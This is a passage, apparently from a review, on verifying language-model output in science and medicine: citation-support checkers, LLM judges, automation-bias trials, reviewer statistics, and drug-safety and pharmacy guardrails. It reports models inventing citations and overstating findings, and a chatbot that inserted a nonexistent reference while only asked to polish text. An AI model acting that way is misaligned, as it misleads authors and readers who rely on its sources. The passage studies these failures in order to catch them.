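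The checker then has to find the passage that bears on the claim. *RefVerifier* (2026), a prototype for reviewers of software engineering papers, looks for a free copy of each cited work, searches it for relevant passages and gives a verdict with an explanation. It found open-access text for 57.6% of references. It located the evidence 98% of the time when it had only an abstract to search, but 68% of the time in complete papers. If the 68% rate held for all the references with open-access text, it would find the right passage in the full text for about 39% of references overall. Abstracts are easier to search, but they often leave out the conditions that show a claim is overstated.

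In the last step, a language model or a person compares the claim with the passage. The passage may support the claim, contradict it or fail to settle it. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025) describes a mouse experiment by Kamal and colleagues that can illustrate all three verdicts. The experimenters activated neurons that regulate body temperature. Mice that were then allowed to cool had smaller brain injuries than untreated mice, but mice kept warm did not benefit. The claims below are invented.

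| Claim that cites the experiment | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Activating these neurons and letting the body cool reduces brain injury in mice | Supported | The cooled mice had smaller injuries |
| Activating these neurons protects mice even at normal body temperature | Contradicted | The mice kept warm did not benefit |
| Activating these neurons protects the human brain | Not settled | The experiment included only mice |

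The third claim is a typical overstatement. It cites a real paper on the right subject and shares most of its words with a true claim, so a check based on similar wording would probably pass it. The paper also won't contain a sentence denying that the treatment works in people, so a checker can catch the overstatement only by noticing that all the evidence comes from mice.

### How to count a partly supported claim

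Checkers classify overstatement differently, which greatly affects the results they report. *InsightRAG* (2026), which tests a system for writing literature surveys, labels claims as fully supported, partially supported or unsupported. Overstated claims count as partially supported, and the published rate of supported claims includes partially supported ones. The "unsupported" label covers claims that the cited paper contradicts and claims it doesn't address. *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* (2026) uses five labels, including separate ones for overstated claims, contradicted claims, interpretations and facts that the evidence doesn't cover.

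*OpenBioRQ* (2026) tests AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions. Its citation audit took 4,649 citations whose identifiers led to real records and used a language model to rate how well each one supported the claim next to it. The ratings were full support for 37.4%, partial support for 46.7% and no support for 15.9%. The share of supported citations could therefore be reported as 37% or 84%, depending on whether partial support counts.

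A source may support only part of a sentence because the sentence cites two papers, one for each half, or because it has a single citation and overstates what that source found. Only the second case is a fault, and a rate that combines the two hides it. For scientific use, it is safer to start by counting only full support and have a person check the partly supported claims.

The audit also found no detectable link between whether an answer cited a wrong paper and whether it was otherwise well grounded. So finding an answer sound gives a reader no particular reason to trust its references.

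### SourceCheckup

*An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Kevin Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents SourceCheckup, one of the largest tests of whether sources support the statements that cite them. Seven language models answered 800 medical questions and gave their sources. The software split each answer into statements, downloaded the cited pages and had a language model judge whether they supported each statement. This produced about 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. The automated verdicts agreed with those of a panel of doctors about 88% of the time.

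Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of the answers were not fully supported by their sources. GPT-4o (2024) with web search did best, but about 30% of its statements lacked support, and nearly half of its answers were not fully supported.

Those two figures suggest that unsupported statements cluster in the same answers. If each statement had an independent 30% chance of lacking support, only 17% of five-statement answers would be fully supported (0.7<sup>5</sup>), but slightly more than half of the answers were. A checker that finds one unsupported statement should therefore check the rest of that answer more closely.

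SourceCheckup measures whether the cited source supports a statement, so an unsupported statement may still be true. A model can output a correct fact from its training and cite a page that doesn't contain it. The patient isn't misled about the fact, but nobody can use the source to confirm it.

### What retrieval changes

Retrieval-augmented generation should reduce the problem, because the model is given the source text when it writes. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes such a system, built on 45 million open-access papers split into 250-word passages. For each question, the system collects passages from these papers and from web searches, and a second program ranks them by relevance. A language model drafts an answer with citations, criticises the draft, retrieves more passages if something is missing, and revises. The same model then checks that the passages support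 the statements that need a citation.

The team graded the citations by F1, scaled here from 0 to 100. The score combines the share of statements needing support that their citations back up with the share of citations that are relevant and necessary.

| Subject of the questions | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with retrieved passages | GPT-4o with all of OpenScholar's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science | 0.1 | 31.1 | 39.5 |
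| Biomedicine | 0.2 | 36.3 | 51.5 |
| Neuroscience | 0.1 | 21.9 | 43.5 |

Much of the first jump comes from citing papers that exist. GPT-4o on its own invented 78% to 90% of its citations, and an invented paper can't support anything. The difference between the last two columns is a better measure of support, because both versions cite real passages. The extra steps raised that score by 8 to 22 points. A much smaller model that the team trained for the task did better than GPT-4o in computer science (47.9) and neuroscience (56.8), so careful use of sources doesn't depend only on a model's size.

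Sixteen scientists also compared the system's answers with answers written by experts, and they preferred those from the GPT-4o version 70% of the time. They judged each answer as a whole, including how much it covered, so the 70% can't be converted into a rate of supported claims.

In the final check, the model looks for a passage to attach to any claim that lacks a citation. If the claim came from the model's memory, it ends up citing a source that wasn't used to write it, and the model may accept a passage that is only loosely related. Deleting the claim would be safer, though the answer would then cover less.

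Search improved citations in a newer test, *MagTrace* (2026), which has a model report the magnetic order of materials (how the magnetic moments of their atoms line up) and cite papers for each answer. Its "citation integrity" score requires a paper to exist, be eligible and support the claim. The score was 0.425 when the model worked from memory, 0.812 after one search and 0.867 for an agent that could keep searching.

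| Condition | Citations with a readable abstract | Contradicted by the abstract | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| From memory | 122 | 21 | 17% |
| One search | 1,274 | 65 | 5% |
| Full agent | 550 | 36 | 7% |

Most of the improvement came from the first search. The share of contradicted citations rose slightly with further searching, but this could be due to chance. In both conditions with search, citations whose abstracts didn't address the claim were more common than contradicted ones. Some of those papers may give the magnetic order in the full text, so the score could understate the model's citation accuracy.

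Retrieval considerably reduces unsupported claims but doesn't eliminate them. *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* makes the same observation about medical systems and argues for checking each fact in a long answer against its source.

### When the judge is another language model

In nearly all of these tests, a language model judges whether a source supports a claim. There is little alternative at this scale, since having experts read 58,000 pairs would be too expensive. But the judge may make the same mistake about a passage as the model that wrote the claim, particularly if they are the same model or were trained on similar text.

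Suppose 100 claims are unsupported, and a judge model catches 80% of the errors it doesn't share with the writer model. If it shares none, 20 get through. If 40 of the 100 come from a misreading that both models make, the judge misses all 40 and 12 of the other 60, so 52 get through. A test with errors planted by human annotators might not reveal this, because people don't necessarily make the mistakes that two language models have in common.

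*OpenBioRQ* gives some idea of how much the choice of judge matters. Its table compares how often two judges, a GLM model and Opus, decided that a real citation did not support its claim.

| Model that wrote the citations | Real citations | No support, GLM as judge | No support, Opus as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
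| All | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

The GLM judge was stricter than Opus with the other two models' citations but more lenient with those of GLM-5.1, as one would expect if judges favour writing from their own family. This evidence is weak because the gap for GLM-5.1 is about eight citations. The evidence for an overall difference between the judges is stronger, since changing the judge cut the rate of unsupported citations by a third for the same citations.

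Agreement with doctors is a better foundation, but SourceCheckup's judge still disagreed with the panel about 12% of the time. If that rate applied to GPT-4o's answers and every disagreement went the same way, the true share of unsupported statements could be as low as 18% or as high as 42%. The real uncertainty is probably smaller, because disagreements in opposite directions would partly cancel out. The panel isn't a perfect standard either, since whether a source supports a statement is partly a matter of opinion. Liu and colleagues found that two annotators agreed only moderately on what was wrong with the same citations.

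A judge from a different developer should share fewer of the writer's mistakes. This is consistent with Tan and colleagues' work on repeated errors, in which a second model helped catch mistakes that the first made consistently. Instructions can help too. *InsightRAG* tells its judge to read the whole paper, ignore outside knowledge and identify the strongest passage and its page. Ordinary code could then confirm that a quoted passage is in the paper, which would be a useful hard guardrail against invented evidence. Deciding whether the passage justifies the claim would still take judgement, but a person can do it much faster with the passage already on the screen.

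### Statements that no source can settle

Some statements in a scientific report can't be checked against a source passage, because the system that wrote the report produced them itself. Kosmos, an AI research system from Edison Scientific, is a good test case. A scientist gives it a dataset and an aim, and it spends up to 12 hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses. In an average run it reads 1,500 papers and executes 42,000 lines of code. Each statement in its final reports cites either a paper or the notebook containing the analysis.

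Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports and had scientists from the relevant fields mark each as supported or refuted. The scientists couldn't see the code or papers that Kosmos had cited. They repeated analyses, searched the literature to check factual statements, and judged whether interpretations followed reasonably from the results. The counts below are inferred from the percentages in the paper.

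| Origin of the statement | Judged accurate | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

There are only 19 interpretations, so by chance alone their true rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 77%. They still look clearly less reliable than the rest.

The literature figure is based on whether the scientists could verify a statement anywhere in the literature, so a true statement with an irrelevant citation would count as accurate. One Kosmos statement they rejected was that carnosine, a small molecule found in the body, has "specialized roles" at the cell membrane, including binding metals and removing certain reactive molecules. The evaluator agreed that carnosine binds metals but found little support for the rest. Reading the cited sources closely could have exposed this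 overstatement.

Catching errors in data analysis requires a fresh analysis of the original data. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between carnosine and a group of membrane fats in mice kept warm. When the evaluator repeated the analysis, the correlation was weak and not statistically significant. Kosmos had apparently mixed up the values for some of the mice. A support checker that compared the sentence with the cited notebook might have found a perfect match, since the mistake would be in the notebook too.

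Interpretations are even harder to check. In another statement, Kosmos correctly reported that polyunsaturated fats made up 31.0% of one class of membrane fats in the cooled mice and 30.0% in the warm ones. It concluded that this "modest yet coherent shift" pointed to a mechanism for adapting to cold. The evaluator accepted the numbers but not the conclusion, because the untreated mice, at 30.6%, did not differ significantly from either group, and the change may have been too small to affect how the membrane works. A lookup would find textbook support for the general principle that such fats keep membranes fluid in the cold, but it would not show whether a difference of one percentage point matters in these mice.

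Mitchener and colleagues attribute the weak interpretations to a tendency to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones. They also acknowledge that Kosmos makes claims that are too strong, and that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important.

A checker can at least recognise these statements and stop looking for a passage that doesn't exist. The "interpretation" label in *Defensive Writing in GPT Models* identifies them, and a routing rule could send every statement with that label straight to a specialist. A specialist could manage the number in one report. A typical Kosmos report has three or four sections with about 25 claims each, so at the audit's proportions it would contain 14 to 19 interpretations, six to eight of them wrong.

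## Do human reviewers catch the errors that reach them?

Sending a doubtful statement to a specialist helps only if the specialist notices the error. In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, primary care doctors reviewed a language model's draft replies to patients' messages. Some drafts contained factual errors or harmful omissions, and the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average.

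If the reviewer in the earlier routing example did no better, checking the gene link would still be worth doing, but a specialist would approve two out of three errors.

### What reviewers are asked to do

Human verification can mean several different jobs, which make different demands on the reviewer.

| Job | Knowledge | Time | Power to reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading everything | Enough to judge every topic in the text | Grows with the length of the text | Can correct or withhold any sentence |
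| Reading what is flagged | Enough to judge the flagged claims | Grows with the number of flags | Covers only what the software flagged |
| Auditing a sample | Enough to judge every topic in the sample | Fixed by the size of the sample | Useful only if the auditor can stop or recall the whole batch |
| Settling disagreements | Ideally more than the first reviewers have | Grows with the number of disputes | Needs the final word |

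Errors can be rare enough that the attention of reviewers who read everything drifts. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* cites a study by Asgari and colleagues in which clinicians annotated 12,999 sentences from model-written medical notes. The hallucination rate was 1.47%, or about one sentence in 68, and 44% of the hallucinations could have affected the patient's care. The notes also had an omission rate of 3.45%. To find an omission, a reviewer needs to compare the note with the record of the consultation.

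An audit estimates how many errors get through, but it corrects only the outputs in the sample. For *Trial Files*, a tool that summarises clinical trials for doctors, an annotator compared 30 randomly chosen summaries with the published abstracts on seven points, such as the sample size and the main outcome. A sample of 30 can reveal a bad system but can't show that a system is very good. Even if all 30 summaries were correct, the true share of faulty ones, *p*, could be as high as the value that solves

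$$(1-p)^{30} = 0.05$$

which is about 9.5%, at 95% confidence. It would take about 300 summaries without a fault to bring that limit down to 1%.

When reviewers disagree, a third person usually decides. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of GPT-4's replies to messages from teenage patients and the adults acting for them. Two paediatricians reviewed the replies, and a third resolved their differences.

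Official definitions of human oversight cover a similar range. The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), from the European Commission's expert group on AI, call a system "human-in-the-loop" if a person can intervene in every decision, and note that this is often neither possible nor desirable. In a "human-on-the-loop" system, people can intervene in its design and monitor it as it runs, which is closer to auditing a sample. In a "human-in-command" system, a person oversees the whole system and decides when to use it.

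The European Union's AI Act of 2024 is more specific about the reviewer's powers. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, so that human overseers can disregard, override or reverse an output and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article explicitly mentions. The Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, so a laboratory building a tool for its own studies may have to set its own rules.

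Professional groups have begun to do so. *A pragmatic workflow for integrating large language models into toxicological risk assessment* (Bassan, Amberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes that models help with searching, extracting details and summarising, while toxicologists keep control of the interpretation and final conclusion. The paper describes the workflow as a hypothesis and bases it on a single case study. Like the AI Act, the workflow relies on people who can recognise a bad output.

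### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it in medicine, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). They can measure the bias by giving experts advice known to be wrong and counting how often the experts accept it.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of this kind, run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The 44 doctors had all completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate their output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

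Three doctors who didn't know each participant's group scored the answers for the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the flawed set. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' top diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the flawed set.

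These averages include the three cases in which both groups saw sound advice. If the whole loss came from the other three, it was about 28 points per flawed case. Doctors could also ignore the model, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it, so the effect on those who did was probably larger.

The doctors who were misled in three cases also missed the correct help that the comparison group received. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't separate the two effects. Other evidence suggests that wrong advice is itself harmful. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations pushed accuracy well below the level that people reached unaided.

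In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) studied GPT-4's own errors, which were numerous enough to make planted ones unnecessary. They asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 real cases, each from a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without a model. The others saw either GPT-4's diagnosis alone, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

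| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's accuracy | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Change in radiologists' accuracy, compared with no model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis alone | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points |
| Ranked list of five | 65% (top item) | 63–80% | +2.5 points |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points |

Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant. Radiologists may have followed the list's top item so often when it was wrong because the list looks like the work of a doctor who has carefully considered several possibilities. But "followed" means only that the radiologist's diagnosis matched the top item, so it includes radiologists who would have made the same mistake anyway. The three formats also produced different errors, and each rate is based on only four to seven wrong diagnoses.

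Experience offers some protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* also describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The suggestions were right for the first ten images, which built trust, and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and involved no language model, so the figures measure how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine, not how often a real product would mislead them.

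Passerini, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering effective hybrid human-LLM reasoning and decision making*, describe the paradox that a person must already know the right answer to be reliably safe from a model's errors. This is too pessimistic when a reviewer can look up the answer, such as whether a reference exists. The paradox applies more strongly to interpretations like those in the Kosmos reports, which no lookup can settle. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* likewise reports that people defer more to a machine as its output gets harder to verify.

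None of these experiments matches ordinary scientific review. Half of the advice was wrong in the flawed arm of the Pakistani trial, and between 20% and 35% of GPT-4's diagnoses were wrong in the radiology experiment. A reviewer who meets one error in 68 sentences has less reason to stay alert and might do worse. But a scientist whose name will be on the paper has more at stake than a volunteer working through fictitious patients, and usually has more than 12 minutes to review the work.

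### When the reviewer is weaker than the model

A reviewer can also reject correct output. Passerini and colleagues point out that professionals are often overconfident, and that people who have seen a model fail may start to disregard its sound advice. A reviewer therefore improves the output only if the errors they remove outweigh the errors they add.

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, which makes different measures comparable:

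$$g = J\,\frac{\bar{x}_{\text{together}} - \bar{x}_{\text{baseline}}}{s}$$

The numerator is the difference in average performance, *s* is the standard deviation of individual scores, and *J* is a small-sample correction slightly below 1. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64), but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

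When people were better than the AI on their own, combining the two worked better than either alone (*g* = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's alone (*g* = −0.54). One of the experiments tested both situations, keeping the design and the AI's accuracy the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
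| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to trust the AI. People who judged hotel reviews did barely better than chance, so they presumably couldn't tell which of the AI's answers to overrule.

The pattern has persisted with newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for experiments with generative AI and extract the data, while the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. The October 2026 update covers 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people or AI alone (*g* = −0.35), though only 171 of the 1,955 results allowed the second comparison.

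The danger for verification is easy to put into numbers. Suppose that 5% of a model's claims are wrong and that a reviewer corrects a third of those errors but spoils 2% of the correct claims (an invented figure). With the formula that Polat and colleagues derived for database checks, the error rate after the review is

$$0.05 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 0.95 \times 0.02 \approx 5.2\%$$

The review leaves the text slightly worse. As models improve, reviewers have fewer errors to remove and more correct claims to get wrong, so the same reviewer does more harm. One precaution is to let reviewers flag anything but require a source for any factual change.

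The meta-analysis does not settle whether human verification works. About 85% of the results in the 2024 version came from tasks in which people chose among fixed options, usually after seeing the AI's choice. These people mostly had the same information as the AI. Someone checking a scientific claim can open the cited paper, query a database or repeat the analysis, and so can find evidence that the model never used. The experiments also measured average performance, but a reviewer may be worthwhile even if they stop only one dangerous error in a hundred pages.

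Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of the task to people and AI in advance, as a hybrid guardrail does when software looks up references and a specialist judges the inferences. In the 2026 update, dividing the work was associated with better results, but Vaccaro and colleagues treat the idea that it improves results as a hypothesis, because the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways too.

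### An expert who did check

Reviewers can miss an invented reference even when they know to look for one. Maxim Topaz, who later led the *Lancet* audit of invented references, told 林 (2026), in the Chinese-language interview *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had used a chatbot to polish a commentary for a journal. He knew that models invent sources, so he checked all the references, and he revised the text several times. He still missed a nonexistent source that the chatbot had inserted, and the journal's editor queried it.

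Accounts differ on who else missed it. According to CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the reference passed several layers of peer review before the editor noticed it. Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*, mentions only that the journal asked questions a few weeks after submission. The CBS version is plausible, since the bioRxiv comparison showed that peer reviewers overlook most invented references.

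It isn't clear whether Topaz overlooked the reference while checking or whether the chatbot added it after he had finished. A reference checker would have helped if he overlooked it, but if the chatbot added it later, his check may have been sound for a version of the text that he didn't submit. He had asked only for polishing, so the reference list should not have changed, and a few lines of code could have compared the lists before and after. In either case, the final check has to come after the model's last edit.

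### When experts disagree

All these tests depend on someone knowing the right answer, but in some fields competent people reach different ones. Bassan and colleagues used ChatGPT to help work out the permitted daily exposure for a chemical called acetyl tributyl citrate, meaning the daily dose that toxicologists expect to pose no health risk. The model's answers varied from run to run. Bassan and colleagues attribute this partly to the model and partly to the task, in which experts can reasonably draw different conclusions from the same evidence.

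Reviewers can disagree about whether an output is wrong, as an invented example shows. To estimate a safe daily dose for people, toxicologists typically take a dose that did no harm to animals, scale it to a person's weight and divide by safety factors. Suppose the harmless daily dose for rats is 100 mg per kilogram, which scales to 5,000 mg for a 50 kg person. One toxicologist might divide by 5 for the difference between rats and people and by 10 for differences among people, which gives 100 mg. A second might divide by a further 5 because the rats received the chemical for only three months, which gives 20 mg. If a model writes "100 mg", the first will pass it and the second will call it five times too high.

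Disagreement also limits how accurately anyone can measure a guardrail. Suppose two reviewers each give the right verdict on 90% of claims and make their mistakes independently. They will agree on

$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 82\%$$

of the claims. If researchers use one of these reviewers as the standard, a perfect automatic checker will appear to be 90% accurate. A checker that copies the reviewer's mistakes will appear to be better than the perfect one.

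Clear criteria can reduce disagreement between reviewers. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), two doctors graded diagnostic answers with a detailed scoring guide, and their scores had a correlation of 0.91. Such a guide works when experts have agreed in advance on what counts as a good answer. On an open scientific question, a third reviewer can settle the decision, but that doesn't make the losing view wrong. It would be more honest to record both positions in the output, along with the assumption that separates them.

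### Judging before seeing the model's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, an effect called anchoring. Reviewers could counter this by committing to their own judgement before they see the model's. Everett and colleagues tested this approach on 70 American doctors. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to compare its analysis with the doctor's, list agreements and disagreements, and criticise both.

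Doctors scored 75% with conventional resources, 82% when they judged first and then saw the model's analysis, and 85% when they saw the model's analysis first. The three-point difference between the two orders could be due to chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a gap of about ten points or more. On the final diagnosis and next steps, scores were 8.9 points higher when doctors saw the analysis first. The model averaged 87% on its own, so doctors usually did well by staying close to its answer. The researchers planted no errors, so the trial doesn't show whether judging first protects people from wrong advice.

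In the same study, doctors who judged first gave their answers to the model along with the case, and the model's supposedly independent analysis tended to repeat them. In a sample of 29 such cases, the model's list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model had gone first. A system meant to produce two independent opinions has to keep the doctor and the model from seeing each other's answers until both are complete.

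Judging first also leaves a record of what the reviewer thought before consulting the model. This let Everett and colleagues see that scores for doctors' final decisions rose in 36% of cases after they consulted the model and fell in 8%. An operator with such records could examine the cases that got worse to find out which kinds of output mislead people.

The comparison and criticism built into the system may matter more than the order. In an earlier trial using the same cases, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024) found that giving doctors an ordinary chatbot didn't significantly improve their scores, although the model alone had a median score of 92%.

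### Evidence beside the claim, and warnings on doubtful output

If people defer more when checking is hard, putting the relevant source passage next to each claim should help. There is little direct evidence for this, because most experiments have tested explanations written by the model, which can repeat its mistake in more detail. The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 update linked them to larger gains over people working alone.

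The radiology experiment is ambiguous in the same way. Step-by-step reasoning had an advantage partly because GPT-4 made fewer errors in that format. The advantage remained when Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for whether the model was right, but disappeared when they compared only the cases in which all the formats were right or all were wrong. A passage that ordinary code copies from a paper should be safer than the model's reasoning because the model can't alter it, though someone could still choose the wrong passage.

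The evidence for warnings is better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) studied 72 doctors who had been trained in AI. The doctors received six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a red, amber or green light. The rating was the average verdict of three language models from different families.

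Doctors who saw the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). That is about half the loss in the 2025 trial from Pakistan, but the two trials used different models and comparison groups, so one can't conclude that warnings recover half of that loss. The effect of the lights also can't be separated from that of the general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes.

This hybrid guardrail can also increase a doctor's trust in a wrong recommendation. If all three rating models share ChatGPT's error, the doctor sees a green light and has more reason to accept it. Each light also covered a whole recommendation, whereas a warning in a long scientific report would have to mark the doubtful phrase. Reviewers might then skim the unmarked text, where the errors that models repeat consistently are most likely to be.

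### Planted errors and paired reviewers

Operators can use the researchers' method and plant known errors in the material they send for review. Suppose a reviewer catches 12 of 20 planted errors and finds nine real ones in the same text. The reviewer's detection rate is about 60%, so the text probably contained around 15 real errors, of which about six remain. With only 20 planted errors, the true detection rate could be anywhere from about 36% to 81%, so comparing reviewers takes many rounds. The planted errors also have to be as hard to spot as the real ones, and someone must remove them all before releasing the text.

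A second reviewer can raise the detection rate directly. If two people each catch a third of the errors independently, together they catch

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{2}{3}\right)^2 \approx 56\%$$

Reviewers tend to catch the same errors. Suppose neither reviewer can detect half the errors, and each independently catches two thirds of the rest. Each still has a detection rate of one third, but together they catch only 44%. A second reviewer also adds false alarms, since the system has to handle anything either reviewer flags.

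Paired reviews also provide an estimate of what both people missed, without any planted errors. Suppose Anna finds 12 errors and Ben finds 10, with six in common. Ben found six of Anna's 12, which suggests that he catches about half of all errors, so his 10 imply a total of about 20. Together they found 16, and roughly four are left. The general formula is

$$\text{total errors} \approx \frac{n_{\text{Anna}} \times n_{\text{Ben}}}{n_{\text{both}}}$$

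Errors that are hard for everyone to find make this estimate too low, and any contact between the reviewers does too. If Ben sees Anna's marks before he starts, he will find more of the errors she found, and the formula will give a very low number of remaining errors.

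## How are the checks joined, and how much accuracy do they add?

A second check improves accuracy only if it catches errors that the first one missed. Most systems that join several checks come from medicine, and few of their developers have measured what each check contributes.

### A drug-safety pipeline, layer by layer

Drug companies must collect reports of harm that their products may have caused. A report from Japan mixes free text with coded fields, and someone has to turn it into an English narrative before safety specialists elsewhere can use it. In *The Need for Guardrails with Large Language Models in Medical Safety-Critical Settings* (2024), Hakim, Painter and colleagues used a language model to do this with reports from the drug company GSK, and designed three automatic checks to go with the model. *Scientific Reports* published a journal version, *The need for guardrails with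 large language models in pharmacovigilance*, in July 2025.

The model, mt5-xl, was small and already old, dating from 2021. The team chose it from three candidates that could run on its own servers, then trained it further on about 131,000 reports in four languages, paired with English summaries written by contractors. Those summaries also had faults. Bilingual experts reviewed 210 of the Japanese cases and found only 29 translations that neither added nor left out information.

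Before the model writes anything, one check turns each incoming document into a vector and measures its distance from the most similar reports in the training data. A distant document may not be a safety report, so the system can discard or flag it. The team tested this on 25 documents that didn't belong, including 14 Wikipedia articles and seven fake case reports. The AUROC was 0.80, so a misplaced document was farther away than a real report in 80% of random pairs. With so few misplaced documents, the true AUROC could easily be 0.7 or 0.9.

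After the model has written its text, a hard guardrail compares the drugs named in the source with those named in the output. It looks for entries from GSK's drug dictionary in both texts, treats a brand name and its generic equivalent as the same drug, and trips if

$$D_{\text{source}} \neq D_{\text{output}}$$

where *D* is the set of drugs it finds. A drug that appears only in the output may be an invention, and one that appears only in the source may be an omission. Hakim and colleagues treat a wrong drug name as a "never event", a term doctors use for an error so serious and so preventable that it should never happen.

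The last automatic check, a soft guardrail, computes the entropy of each token and highlights the most uncertain 10% of the text, with stronger shades for the top 5% and 1%. A person would then review the highlighted passages and any case that triggered the hard guardrail, although software might correct some of those cases first. This routing was only planned, so the team tested the layers separately and never measured the whole chain.

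Drug-safety experts graded the model's output for the 210 cases. Drug names or drug information were wrong in 59% of the outputs according to the paper's text, or 127 (60%) according to its table. The reported harm or its outcome was wrong or missing in 71%, and the experts judged 35% of the outputs clinically accurate. A current model would presumably do much better, so the results are better evidence about the checks than about how often models make such errors today.

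In a random sample of 20 cases, the hard guardrail caught every drug name the model invented. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if each case contained one invented name, the true miss rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence.

The guardrail could miss a misspelled name if the output also spells it correctly elsewhere. Suppose an output writes the vaccine's name correctly as Rotarix in one sentence and as "Rotarex" in the next. The dictionary search ignores "Rotarex" because it is not an entry, finds Rotarix in both texts and passes the output. If "Rotarex" were the only mention, the guardrail would trip, because Rotarix would be missing from the output.

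The same comparison worked poorly for symptoms and other adverse events. It found many mismatches even in the human translations, perhaps because the names of adverse events contain so many ordinary words. Using it as a hard guardrail would therefore block a lot of good output. But a check limited to drugs would miss many errors. Since 149 outputs had a wrong or missing event and only 127 had a drug error, at least 22 of the 83 outputs with no drug error had a wrong or missing event.

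The more accurate outputs had higher average token entropy. Hakim and colleagues suggest that the model was more confident on the cases it was likelier to get wrong. A reviewer who first read the outputs with the highest average entropy would therefore start with the better ones. The highlighting might still help, since it compares words within one output, but the only evidence for this is a single worked example.

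The team also gives a reason to put the hard guardrail before the human reviewer. Someone who reads and corrects an invented drug name may later remember the name as real.

### MEDIC and the value of stopping

Amazon Pharmacy has tested a hybrid guardrail in daily work. When a doctor's prescription arrives, a technician types the directions in a standard form and a pharmacist checks them. An error can be fatal, for example if "once weekly" becomes "once daily" for the drug methotrexate. *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that suggests directions for the technician to accept, edit or ignore.

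MEDIC gives its language model very little freedom. Hand-written rules first expand the doctor's abbreviations. A small model called DistilBERT then picks out the parts of the direction, such as the verb, dose, route and frequency. Ordinary code assembles these into a sentence and fills gaps from a catalogue of medicines. MEDIC stops without making a suggestion if any of these conditions holds:

- A part conflicts with the catalogue, such as "apply" for a tablet.
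- The model has found two values for the same part.
- There is a dose but no verb, for a drug that needs one.
- There is no frequency.
- The drug is a tablet or capsule and there is no dose.

The technician then has to work from the prescription without help. A pharmacist checks the result in either case.

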